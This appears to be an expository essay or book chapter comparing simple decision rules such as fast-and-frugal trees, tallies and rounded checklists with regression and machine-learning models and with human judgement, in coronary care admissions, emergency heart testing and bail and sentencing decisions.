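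Green and Smith (1988), in *Evaluation of Two Acute Cardiac Ischemia Decision-Support Tools*, reviewed the records of 108 patients these doctors had admitted with suspected heart trouble. Only 24 (22%) had suffered a heart attack. Green and Mehr (1997) reported in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?*, a paper on a later trial at the same hospital, that 97 of the 108 had gone to the unit. A bed there cost $990 a day, compared with $597 for an ordinary bed with a heart monitor. The ordinary wards also had defibrillators, so a patient whose heart attack had been overlooked was in less danger there than at home.

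### The chart and the tree

The hospital first tried the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a logistic regression. It estimates the probability p that the patient's heart muscle is short of blood, which includes heart attacks and some milder conditions. It uses seven yes-or-no findings, three of them from the ECG. Two of those concern the ST segment, a stretch of the tracing that may shift up or down when the heart lacks blood, and the third concerns the T wave that follows it. If each finding counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the weights that Green and Smith print give

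log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.17 + 1.00 × (pain in chest or left arm) + 0.71 × (pain is the main complaint) + 0.42 × (earlier heart attack) + 0.51 × (takes nitroglycerin for chest pain) + 0.83 × (ST segment flattened or shifted) + 0.77 × (ST segment shifted) + 1.13 × (abnormal T wave).

The probability is 4% for a patient with none of these findings and 90% for a patient with all of them. A man who comes in because of chest pain, has had a heart attack before and has a normal ECG would have a total of −1.04, which corresponds to 26%.

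Of the 108 patients, 68 scored below 50%. Seven of them had heart attacks, but only three of the 68 used any service that the ordinary wards lacked. Two of those three died, and both had arrived with obvious signs of heart failure. Green and Smith concluded that doctors who combined the instrument with their own judgement could keep most low-scoring patients out of the unit without harming them.

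In November 1987 Green explained the instrument at a department meeting. In alternate weeks for a year from July 1988, the hospital's residents (doctors in specialist training) received pocket cards with the probabilities. The cards made no detectable difference. Residents sent 17 of 30 patients to the unit with the cards and 31 of 59 without them. Both rates were far below the old 90%, but the rate had already fallen before the cards were introduced, when residents sent 28 of 50 patients to the unit in the first half of 1988.

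Green and Mehr suspected that the residents had learned which findings to look for and no longer needed the probabilities. In interviews months later, residents could name the findings but not the numbers. To show how a doctor might decide well without calculating, Green and Mehr described a fast-and-frugal tree, a short sequence of yes-or-no questions in which every question can already end in a decision:

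1. Does the ECG show a change in the ST segment? If so, send the patient to the coronary care unit. If not, go on.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, choose an ordinary bed with a monitor. If so, go on.
3. Is any other finding present, such as an earlier heart attack or an abnormal T wave? If so, send the patient to the unit. If not, choose the ordinary bed.

The man's ECG is normal, so the doctor moves on to the second question. His main complaint is chest pain, so the doctor asks the third, and sends him to the unit because he has had a heart attack before. If the doctor had followed the instrument with a cut-off of 50%, the man would have gone to an ordinary bed.

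### How well each of them did

In *Integrating and Testing Natural Frequencies, Naïve Bayes, and Fast-and-Frugal Trees*, Woike, Hoffrage and Martignon (2017) report how many of the 89 patients in the trial year were on each branch of the tree. The table below combines these numbers with the counts from the two hospital studies. The third column shows sensitivity, the share of heart attack patients sent to the unit, and the last shows the false-alarm rate.

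| Who or what decided | Patients | Heart attacks sent to the unit | Other patients sent to the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, 1984–5 | 108 | at most 23 of 24 (96%) | at least 74 of 84 (88%) |
| Instrument with a 50% cut-off, same patients | 108 | 17 of 24 (71%) | 23 of 84 (27%) |
| Residents, 1988–9 | 89 | 13 of 15 (87%) | 33 to 35 of 74 (45–47%) |
| Tree, same patients | 89 | 15 of 15 (100%) | 35 of 74 (47%) |

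The residents' result is a range because two patients with heart attacks may have moved to the unit only later. The instrument's row doesn't show that it was worse than the tree, because it comes from different patients and a lower cut-off would have caught more heart attacks but also raised more false alarms.

Later writers have claimed more for the tree than these results support. Wang and colleagues report that it was more accurate than both the doctors and the regression, but Green and Mehr wrote only that it performed "as well as" either. No doctor used the tree in their trial, and its perfect record comes from the same 89 patients whose data were used to build it. Only fifteen of them had heart attacks, and a rule that misses one heart attack in ten would catch all fifteen about 21% of the time.

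Counting the findings and sending a patient to the unit if more than two of the seven were present also worked as well as the instrument. As with Dawes's rough weights, most of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which findings matter. The instrument's developers had picked these seven from 57 candidates, so the tree relied on the most important result of the statistical work it was supposed to replace.

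It is also uncertain whether the residents changed their behaviour because they learned the right findings. Colleagues often questioned needless admissions at department meetings, and the residents may have become more careful because they expected criticism. In *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*, an editorial published with the trial, Hagen (1997) attributes much of the change to months of informal feedback. A general change in medical practice is a less likely explanation, because private doctors at the same hospital kept sending about as many patients to the unit as before.

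### Building a tree

Whoever builds a tree must choose the questions, put them in order and decide which answer to each one ends the search. Three questions can be ordered in six ways. Each of the first two questions can end the search on either a yes or a no, which gives four arrangements of exits for each order and 24 possible trees.

Woike and colleagues avoid trying them all by judging each question separately. A question's positive predictive value is the share of patients with a yes answer who have the disease, and its negative predictive value is the share of patients with a no answer who don't. In the Michigan sample, 13 of the 33 patients with a changed ST segment had heart attacks (39%), and 54 of the 56 without one did not (96%). If the builder picks a question for its positive value, a yes ends the search, and if for its negative value, a no ends it. As in take-the-best, the builder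 ignores any overlap between the questions.

The exits determine the balance between missed heart attacks and false alarms. If the doctors had asked only about the ST segment, they would have sent 33 patients to the unit, missed two heart attacks and raised 20 false alarms. The full tree catches those two heart attacks but raises 15 more false alarms, so it is the better rule if missing a heart attack is more than 7.5 times as bad as a needless stay in the unit. If a yes to the chest-pain question had also sent patients straight to the unit, the doctors would have raised at least 45 false alarms without catching any more heart attacks, because the full tree already catches them all.

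Wang and colleagues describe a proof that moving the alarm exits earlier in a tree has the same effect as lowering the threshold for raising an alarm. Choosing the exits is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing the bail judge's threshold. Anyone who copies a tree from another hospital also adopts that hospital's view of how bad missed heart attacks and false alarms are.

A tree loses some detail but gives more reliable estimates. Three yes-or-no questions produce eight combinations of answers, and a doctor could instead use a table showing how often patients with the same answers had heart attacks. In Michigan, only two patients had a changed ST segment, no chest pain as their main complaint and no other finding. Neither had a heart attack, so the table would send the next such patient to an ordinary bed based on two cases. The tree groups this patient with all 33 who had a changed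 ST segment. With many more questions, most combinations would contain no one, as happened with Burgess's 21 factors.

Woike and colleagues compared these methods out of sample on 11 medical data sets. The trees and naive Bayes both generally predicted better than the look-up table. Naive Bayes is a formula that combines all the findings as if they were independent once we know whether the patient is ill. Beating a look-up table is a modest result, because it overfits more easily than almost any other method. A regularised regression or a random forest would be a harder test.

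Wang and colleagues report harder tests, in which trees with suitable exits could beat models designed to find the best cut-off when those models had fewer than about 500 cases to learn from. They add that researchers understand less about when trees work than about when take-the-best works, partly because there is no standard model to test trees against.

### Three questions for a bank

Bank regulators face a similar choice between a calculation and a short list of questions. In *Psychological AI*, Gigerenzer presents a decision tree, from a joint programme of the Bank of England and the Max Planck Institute, for flagging banks that may be in danger of failing. The first question is whether the bank's core capital is below 4.1% of its total assets. If not, the second is whether its market value is below 16.8% of its assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily. If the answer is again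 no, the third is whether its retail loans exceed 1.4 times its retail deposits. A yes to any question gives the bank a red flag, and three noes give it a green one.

Strong figures on two questions can't make up for a weak one on the third. Because every yes leads to a red flag, the order of the questions affects how quickly the regulator finishes but not the verdict. Woike and colleagues call a tree of this shape a rake and expect it to miss few cases but raise many false alarms. This suits a regulator who thinks overlooking a failing bank is much worse than inspecting a sound one.

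The bank tree is easy to check and hard to dispute, but its cut-offs need evidence too. Cut-offs as exact as 4.1% and 16.8% presumably come from data on past banks, and they can overfit just as regression weights can. Gigerenzer himself wants forecasters to test their methods on populations that differ from the ones used to build them, because holding back some cases from the same population is too easy a test. The bank tree would therefore have to be tested on a later crisis with different causes. The Michigan tree's results come from the patients used to build it, so they don't meet even the easier standard.

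### Sixteen thousand variables

The strongest evidence against relying on a few findings comes from a much larger hospital. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits between 2010 and 2015. Doctors there had to decide, at an earlier stage than in Michigan, which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. The tests involved either straining the heart, on a treadmill or with a drug, or threading an instrument into the arteries. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to treatment.

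Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on 16,405 facts about each patient, including diagnoses and laboratory results from the previous two years, and applied it to patients it had not been trained on. They used the model only to pick out groups of patients in which doctors' mistakes were likely. They then looked at what happened to those patients, rather than assuming that a doctor who disagreed with the model was wrong.

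Among patients who had the test, 1% of tests led to treatment in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Overall, the tests cost $89,714 per year of life saved, which many health systems would accept. The cost was $1,352,466 per year of life in the lowest-risk fifth and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. With a limit of $150,000 per year of life, the hospital could have dropped 62% of its tests. Patients would have lost the years of life that those tests saved, at about $265,000 each.

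Untested patients are harder to judge because nobody knows what their tests would have found. This is the selective labels problem, in which we see an outcome only for people who were treated one way. Doctors may also have information that the model lacks, such as how ill a patient looks. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied about ten times as many blockages among high-risk untested patients as the doctors had found in everyone they tested, which is implausible. When the researchers added ECG tracings, which the doctors had seen but the main model had not used, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk untested patients. The doctors therefore had relevant information that was missing from the main model, and a naive comparison would have treated their use of it as a mistake.

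Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at serious heart problems and deaths in the 30 days after each visit. If the doctors had been right to skip the test, these events should have been rare. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 15.6% among those with the highest predicted risk. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test at 2%. Many of these high-risk patients had not even had an ECG, which doctors give to anyone they suspect of heart trouble. This suggests that their doctors had missed the danger, rather than recognised it and thought them too frail for treatment.

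High-risk patients may also die of something a test would not have prevented. To account for this, the researchers compared emergency shifts on which staff test more often with those on which they test less, since patients don't choose their shift. On average, arriving on a high-testing shift had no clear effect on health, but for patients with high predicted risk, it lowered the death rate over the following year by 2.5 percentage points, or about a third. This is the study's best evidence that failing to test them was a mistake. The number of such patients is much less certain, with estimates ranging from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number the hospital currently tests.

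Paying doctors to test less would probably save a hospital money on low-risk patients but also cause some high-risk patients to die, because on shifts where doctors test less, they test fewer patients in both groups.

### Too few facts, or the wrong ones

Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that predicting whom doctors would test took a much simpler model than predicting whose test would be positive. Doctors considered too few facts and gave too much weight to striking ones that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, especially chest pain. This seems to count against a decision tree whose second question is about chest pain.

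Green and Mehr also blamed doctors for attending to the wrong facts, but their remedy was a better short list of questions. Because a doctor's habits are not a tested set of questions, Mullainathan and Obermeyer's finding is stronger evidence against those habits than against decision trees in general. To compare the remedies directly, researchers would have to test a well-built tree and the large model on the same visits.

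The two studies also looked at different patients. The 89 people in Michigan were in hospital because a doctor already suspected a heart problem. The tree sent 29 of them to an ordinary bed at the chest-pain question, and none of the 29 had a heart attack. Mullainathan and Obermeyer worry most about patients whom nobody suspected. There was a hint of this danger even in the earlier Michigan sample, where two of the seven heart attacks among low scorers were painless and occurred in patients with diabetes. If such a patient's ST segment looks normal, a doctor who follows the tree will choose an ordinary bed.

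The hospital's roughly 7,000 tests had found only about 1,000 patients who needed treatment, so the large model had more variables than positive tests to learn from. To handle this, it averaged the predictions of decision trees and a regularised regression, which sets many weights to zero. So even this model left much of its information unused, but the data determined which parts. A hospital with 15 heart attacks a year would need nearly 70 years to collect 1,000 cases.

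### When a simpler rule is worth using

Emergency departments can now test for troponin, a clue that the Michigan tree lacked. Troponin is a component of heart muscle that enters the blood when muscle cells die. Many hospitals measure it twice, one to three hours apart, and can quickly rule out a heart attack in most patients whose levels are low and steady. Doctors often combine these tests with the HEART score, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. A total of three or less means low risk. The score is a tally much like Burgess's, but it includes a more informative measurement. Rapid blood tests also make it less pressing to predict who needs intensive care, because doctors can find out sooner.

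But neither a score nor a model helps patients if doctors don't use it. Hagen describes a trial in which another chest-pain protocol, with eleven variables, changed neither admissions nor costs. Green and Mehr mention two trials in which doctors were free to use a decision aid and mostly ignored it. Suppose doctors on their own catch 85% of heart attacks. If they consult a model for 40% of patients and it catches 95% of the heart attacks among them, the total rises to 89%. If they instead use a tree for 90% of patients and it catches 92%, the total rises to just over 91%. The tree catches more heart attacks overall despite being less accurate, although the model would catch more if the hospital built it into its computers and doctors consulted it for every patient.

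A transparent rule also lets a doctor see what it leaves out. The pocket cards in Michigan warned that people with diabetes may have heart trouble without the usual symptoms. A doctor who knows the three questions can see that none covers diabetes and can make an exception. She can't easily tell what a model with 16,405 variables includes, though it may well include diabetes when she forgets it.

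How much accuracy to give up for these benefits depends on which patients the simple rule gets wrong. If its extra errors only put a few patients in a monitored bed for a needless night, a rule that every doctor remembers is probably worth using. It is not worth the lost accuracy if the errors fall on people who die because nobody suspected a heart attack. A doctor can't apply the rule to a patient she doesn't suspect of having one, but a computer could check every arriving patient's records and prompt the doctor to ask the first question.

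## Judges, machine learning and checklists in New York bail decisions

A court never learns whether a defendant it jailed would have skipped his court date, whereas a hospital can find out what happened to patients it didn't test, because some of them come back with heart attacks. Anyone comparing a bail judge with an algorithm has to deal with this missing information, known as the selective labels problem, first.

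### What jailed defendants would have done

Suppose 200 defendants have identical records, and half of them brought a relative to the hearing, which the court doesn't write down. If the judge released everyone, 10 of the 100 with a relative present would miss their court date, and so would 40 of the other 100. The judge notices the relatives, releases the first group and jails the second. A model trained on the released defendants will predict that 10% of people with this record fail to appear, and will recommend releasing all 200. Based on that prediction, releasing the second group would add 10 missed court dates, but it would actually add 40. The model seems to do better than the judge because nobody can observe how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court.

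In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) got around much of this problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. New York City assigns cases to judges almost at random within a courtroom and shift, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The invented figures below show how this helps, with 1,000 cases for each judge.

| | Released | Missed court |
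|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 135 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 105 |
| Lenient judge's releases, minus the 100 the model ranks riskiest | 800 | 85 |

The strict judge prevents 30 missed court dates by jailing 100 more people than the lenient judge. The model would prevent 50 by jailing the same number. We know every outcome in the last row because the lenient judge released all 900 people and the court recorded whether they appeared.

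This comparison works only for a model that jails more people than the lenient judge. Some defendants stay in jail whichever judge they get, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues had to simulate a range of outcomes under different assumptions about how much the judges had learned from facts outside the data.

### Less crime or fewer people in jail

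Kleinberg and colleagues' model combined many decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the earlier ones, and it used only information that judges had at the hearing. They reported that the city could use it either to jail as many people as before and have up to 24.7% less crime, or to jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more crime. If a court jails 300 of every 1,000 defendants and 100 of the rest get into trouble, the first policy would at best reduce the 100 to about 75 while still jailing 300. The second would at best reduce the number jailed to about 174 while leaving the 100 unchanged. The court can't have both gains in full, and it chooses between them by setting the level of predicted risk above which it jails defendants.

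Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms and judges, that "crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. Violent crime and racial disparities also fell in the simulations. Both policies would release some people whom the judges had jailed, so both percentages depend partly on estimates of what those people would have done.

According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in the study released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. If two judges agree about the risks and one is stricter, the stricter judge should jail everyone the other jails, plus the next riskiest defendants. New York's stricter judges instead jailed additional defendants from the whole range of predicted risk, so their strictness improved safety less than it could have.

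Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The likely reason, as with the models of clinical psychologists, is that the model was more consistent than the people it imitated.

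### Whether a judge could have had good reasons

In the judges' defence, they may have had other aims, or information the model lacked. For example, a judge may release a risky defendant to keep him from losing his job. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their estimated gains held up against some of these concerns. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) ask the more basic question of whether any threshold, together with any private information, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate forecasts.

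Among defendants of the same race and age group, 45% of those one judge releases from the riskiest tenth miss court. Of those she jails from the safest tenth, at most 20% would have missed court, judging by what happened when lenient colleagues released similar people. If she forecasts accurately and applies one threshold to the whole group, the threshold must be at most 20%, because everyone she jails is at or above it and their average risk is at most 20%. It must also be at least 45%, because everyone she releases is at or below it and 45% of those from the riskiest tenth miss court. These can't both be true, so if she does apply one threshold, she must have misjudged the risks, whatever she learned in the courtroom.

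Rambachan and Ludwig applied a test of this kind to the 25 judges with the most cases, who had decided 243,118 cases between them. At least five of these judges (20%) made systematic mistakes in predicting who would miss court. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they found that these judges reacted too little to differences in risk. Replacing the judges who made such mistakes with a statistical rule would have produced results at least as good under a range of views about how to weigh missed court dates against time in jail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan's results for replacing every judge were ambiguous and depended on those views.

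The 20% is a minimum. The test doesn't flag a judge if some preference or private fact could explain her decisions, so the other twenty judges may also forecast badly. But the test could also flag a judge wrongly, because it allows her preferences to depend on only a few recorded facts, such as race and age. If she releases married defendants more readily, and married defendants miss court more often, the test would count her leniency as a forecasting error. Rambachan and Ludwig tried several lists of permitted facts and reached similar conclusions.

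Their conclusion is weaker than Kleinberg's but easier to defend. It gives a court reason to offer help to particular judges, but much less reason to hand every decision to a model.

### A checklist with two questions

A judge may be able to make more consistent forecasts without a computer. *Simple Rules to Guide Expert Classifications* (Jung et al., 2020) proposes a method called select, regress and round. The developer selects a few informative facts, fits a regression to find their weights, then scales and rounds the weights to small whole numbers that anyone can add up mentally. For instance, if the regression gives three facts weights of 1.2, 0.75 and 0.35, multiplying each by 2.5 gives 3, 1.875 and 0.875, which round to 3, 2 and 1.

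Their bail checklist used only the defendant's age and the number of court dates he had missed. Younger people and those with more missed dates received more points, and the judge would release anyone below a chosen total. The checklist was nearly as accurate as machine-learning models that used far more information. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of such rules as a reduction in unnecessary detention with no increase in missed court dates. As in New York, estimating that benefit requires assumptions about people whom the judges had jailed.

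Gigerenzer credits the method to psychology, because rounding gives up precision to improve prediction. He also calls it a hybrid, since machine-learning techniques choose the facts. With thousands of past cases, however, a regression can estimate a few weights quite precisely, and rounding them is unlikely to improve the forecasts. The main advantage of rounding is that a judge can do the sum. Rounding also reduces accuracy very little, which is consistent with what Dawes found about rough weights.

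Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that complex models gain little in this field because courts record a short list of facts about each defendant, such as age, earlier offences and pending charges, while machine learning has its largest advantage with images, sound and text. They call the evidence mixed on whether machine learning predicts crime better than older methods.

Many American courts already use something like Jung's checklist. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores defendants on nine factors, and its developers appear to have found the weights by regression and rounded them. But Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The PSA misclassified more people than the judges did and would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often. So a court can't assume from the New York simulations that its own tool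 would make better decisions than its judges.

Reviews of the instruments in use suggest that they predict moderately well. Researchers usually report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who fails than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite values from 0.64 to 0.73 across studies of six pretrial instruments. The range for sentencing instruments was 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

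AUC measures how well a model ranks defendants by risk, but a judge also needs the predicted probabilities to be accurate. If a developer halved every defendant's predicted probability, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a judge who releases defendants with a predicted risk below 20% would release many more people. To detect such errors, researchers would have to check calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the people with a forecast of 10% do fail, but few report it.

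### COMPAS against people recruited online

The best-known test of a commercial tool examined COMPAS, the program whose score Eric Loomis could not inspect. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guessed whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, according to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a later paper that re-examined the question. The participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that a formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

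Gigerenzer uses the result to argue against black-box algorithms, noting that COMPAS uses more than 130 variables. But the participants learned after each guess whether they had been right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback probably explains their accuracy, because people were considerably less accurate in later studies without immediate feedback. Bail judges work in conditions much closer to the later studies. The participants also read a few relevant facts in a tidy format, whereas a judge has to find them among police reports, lawyers' arguments and her impressions of the defendant.

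The two-variable formula is a more serious challenge to COMPAS because it needs no feedback from case to case, but it is a poor argument against machine learning. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is close to an ordinary weighted sum. A secret formula can be simple, and COMPAS's weak results don't show how a model like Kleinberg's would perform.

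Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who co-wrote the 2026 paper on judges, argues that courts should use only models people can read. Part of her argument is that many models, relying on different variables, often predict about equally well from the same records. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set includes a short formula, a court can choose it and lose almost no accuracy.

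The rest of her case is about fairness to defendants. Criminal records contain many errors, and a defendant who can see how the formula uses his record can point out a conviction that isn't his. Manchanda and colleagues say that black boxes in criminal justice raise serious constitutional concerns and have not proved better than interpretable models. The bail evidence reasonably supports the second claim, because Kleinberg's complex model was shown to beat judges, and it remains unclear how much of that advantage a good checklist would have shared. Where records are much richer, as with the 16,405 facts about each emergency patient, a court or hospital would have to test whether a readable model loses more accuracy.

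### The rules judges already follow

Judges may be using short checklists without saying so. In 2001 Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton used fast-and-frugal trees to model the bail decisions that British magistrates made in an experiment. A rule with only two factors best described the decisions of 75.5% of participants, and Dhami later found the same pattern in the records of two British courts. In an older study that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Trees of this kind predict magistrates' decisions, and they may be poor at predicting how defendants will behave.

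Manchanda and colleagues looked for such rules in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county automatically releases most people charged with misdemeanours. Magistrates hold hearings in the more serious cases, where they can either require money or grant a personal bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return to court. The researchers studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates, who refused a personal bond in 82.5% of them.

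For each magistrate, the researchers generated all the short decision trees that matched the magistrate's decisions about as well as possible. They then removed the cases that all these trees got wrong, about 18% of the total. For each of 17 magistrates, a tree with at most five questions in a row reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions.

That figure overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had already dropped decisions the trees couldn't explain. If 18% of decisions were dropped and a tree gets 85% of the rest right, it reproduces about 70% of all decisions. A rule that always refused a personal bond would match 82.5% of them, though it would get every grant wrong. The trees for several magistrates did find real patterns, since they did well on both grants and refusals.

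The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and found in every one a form filled in wrongly, a record from another county, or a detail from the hearing that was missing from the data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody somewhere else. The county's data showed only the missed date, but the magistrate knew the reason and granted a personal bond. Manchanda and colleagues treat such cases as noise because they wanted to find each magistrate's usual rule, but this defendant's time in custody was a "broken leg", an exceptional fact that made the usual rule wrong for him.

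The magistrates followed different rules. When the researchers matched cases that were similar on paper, they found that the same magistrate made the same decision in both cases 76% of the time, compared with only about 55% for two different magistrates. The decision trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or under. Age mattered to all 21 magistrates, but the weight they gave to other facts, including race, varied widely.

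The 55% figure is harder to interpret than Manchanda and colleagues imply by calling it close to random guessing. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of bonds at random would agree 71% of the time. The lower figure suggests that some magistrates refuse far more often than others, although the way the researchers sampled pairs of cases may also have reduced it. Removing decisions that didn't fit a magistrate's own pattern probably raised the 76%. The gap between 55% and 76% is still large enough to suggest that a defendant's chance of release depends heavily on which magistrate hears the case.

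A common checklist would remove most of that difference between magistrates. The Harris County researchers showed that magistrates disagree, but they had no data on what defendants did after release, so they could not say whose rule a court should adopt.

### Aims that a forecast leaves out

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, stress that nobody has reliable data on who commits crimes, only on whom the police arrest. If 20% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model that predicts rearrest perfectly will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai therefore argue that adjusting such a model for fairness need not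 make it worse at predicting offending, even if it becomes worse at predicting arrests.

The New York studies have the advantage of using missed court dates, which depend less on policing than rearrests do. Missed court dates are still an imperfect measure of flight, because a defendant can miss court while in custody elsewhere.

Dressel, who had tested COMPAS, told Yale Scientific that decisions before trial "shouldn't be based on someone's risk", because nobody should lose their liberty until they have had a fair trial. She was praising New York's bail reform, which allowed people arrested for nonviolent crimes to go free without bail whatever their predicted risk, so a more accurate forecast would not change the decision for them. By one estimate, the reform could reduce the number of people held before trial by 43%, about as much as the best case in Kleinberg's simulation, which held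 crime constant. There was no assurance that crime would stay constant under the reform, but its supporters could accept that because they thought these defendants had a right to go home.

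## Judges and caseworkers who may overrule a risk score

Where courts still set bail by risk, a judge normally sees the score and then decides for herself. An override is a human decision that departs from an algorithm's recommendation. Followers of Meehl expect most overrides to make forecasts worse, while defenders of judges expect judges to use facts that the score leaves out, like Professor Glotz's broken leg. Simulations such as Kleinberg's can't show which side is right, because the model decides alone in them.

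### Sixty-two judges and one score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States that has given judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. Their data cover 37,855 cases decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as earlier convictions, pending charges and age at first arrest. It recommended jail for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges saw the result in a short report, along with details that didn't count toward the score, such as signs of mental illness or a threat to a witness. They usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes.

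The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The algorithm rarely recommended detention, so the two kinds of override were about equally common. Of every 100 defendants, judges detained about ten whom the algorithm would have released and released about nine whom it would have detained.

A judge might override the algorithm simply because she wants to release more or fewer people, and such an override is not evidence of how well she forecasts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have led to only 10 such failures (12.5%), her choices raised the failure rate by 2.5 percentage points.

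Some of those 80 low scorers were in jail, so selective labels are a problem here too. The researchers got around this by using the near-random assignment of judges. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the failure rate among the people she released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which some judges came close to. This gave them an estimate of how often the whole group would have failed, and they did the same for other scores.

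On average, the judges' failure rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, although that figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

The averages show how releasing defendants by lottery could do better than the judges did. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those failed, or about 13 of every 100 people arrested. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7 of every 100 would have failed. The 17 people in jail would then have added only about 1.5 failures, a rate of 9%, so the judges seem to have jailed people who were safer than the ones they released. Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everyone would have lowered the failure rate. It would still have raised the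 number of failures, from about 13 to about 15 per 100. The 9% is very uncertain, because an error of one point in the 14.7 changes it by about six points. The jailed defendants may have been about as risky as the rest.

The researchers also tested a machine-learning model of Kleinberg's type on the same facts. It lowered the failure rate by only 0.4 points more than a simple tally did. The average judge's departures from the tally therefore raised the failure rate by six times as much as switching from the tally to the more complex model would have lowered it.

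### What the better judges knew

Judges differed in skill, and the differences seem to have persisted. A judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after an adjustment for noise. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, had similar experience and politics, and were no more likely to have a law degree. Former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only clear association among eight characteristics, so it may be due to chance.

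The results for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10%, so Angelova and colleagues called a judge "high-skill" if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. That group probably includes some judges who don't beat the algorithm, which weakens the contrasts between the groups.

The high-skill and low-skill judges used the recorded facts in almost the same way. When the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from those facts, the two models had nearly identical failure rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The low-skill judges did worse than the model that imitated them, as clinical psychologists had in the older studies, but the high-skill judges did better than their model. This is good evidence that the high-skill judges had useful private information, since a judge who only applies a fixed policy inconsistently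 should do worse than a model of that policy.

In a survey of 28 of the judges, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, and less to race. Court records fit this fairly well. Among defendants with the same score, low-skill judges demanded money bail 9.9 percentage points more often, and high-skill judges imposed drug and alcohol conditions 9.3 percentage points more often. Low-skill judges were also more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of trouble.

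Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from these conditions and not from forecasting. A judge who orders a treatment programme that keeps a defendant out of trouble will have a lower failure rate, even if she judged his risk no better than her colleagues would have.

Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. After a low-skill judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, her release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over her next four shifts. High-skill judges hardly changed. Across all judges, the extra detentions did not detectably lower the failure rate among the people released. Tversky and Kahneman had described this tendency to judge risk by whatever comes easily to mind.

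### Judges with other aims

These comparisons assume that a judge wants only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. The law in that city limits bail judges to these aims, and the results hardly changed when the researchers weighted each missed date or arrest by its cost to society. Angelova and colleagues warn that the method doesn't apply to sentencing, where judges may legitimately pursue several aims.

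Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found such a conflict of aims in Virginia, which gave judges risk scores to use when sentencing people convicted of felonies. Judges did use the scores, giving longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants, whose age raised their scores. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider the young less to blame.

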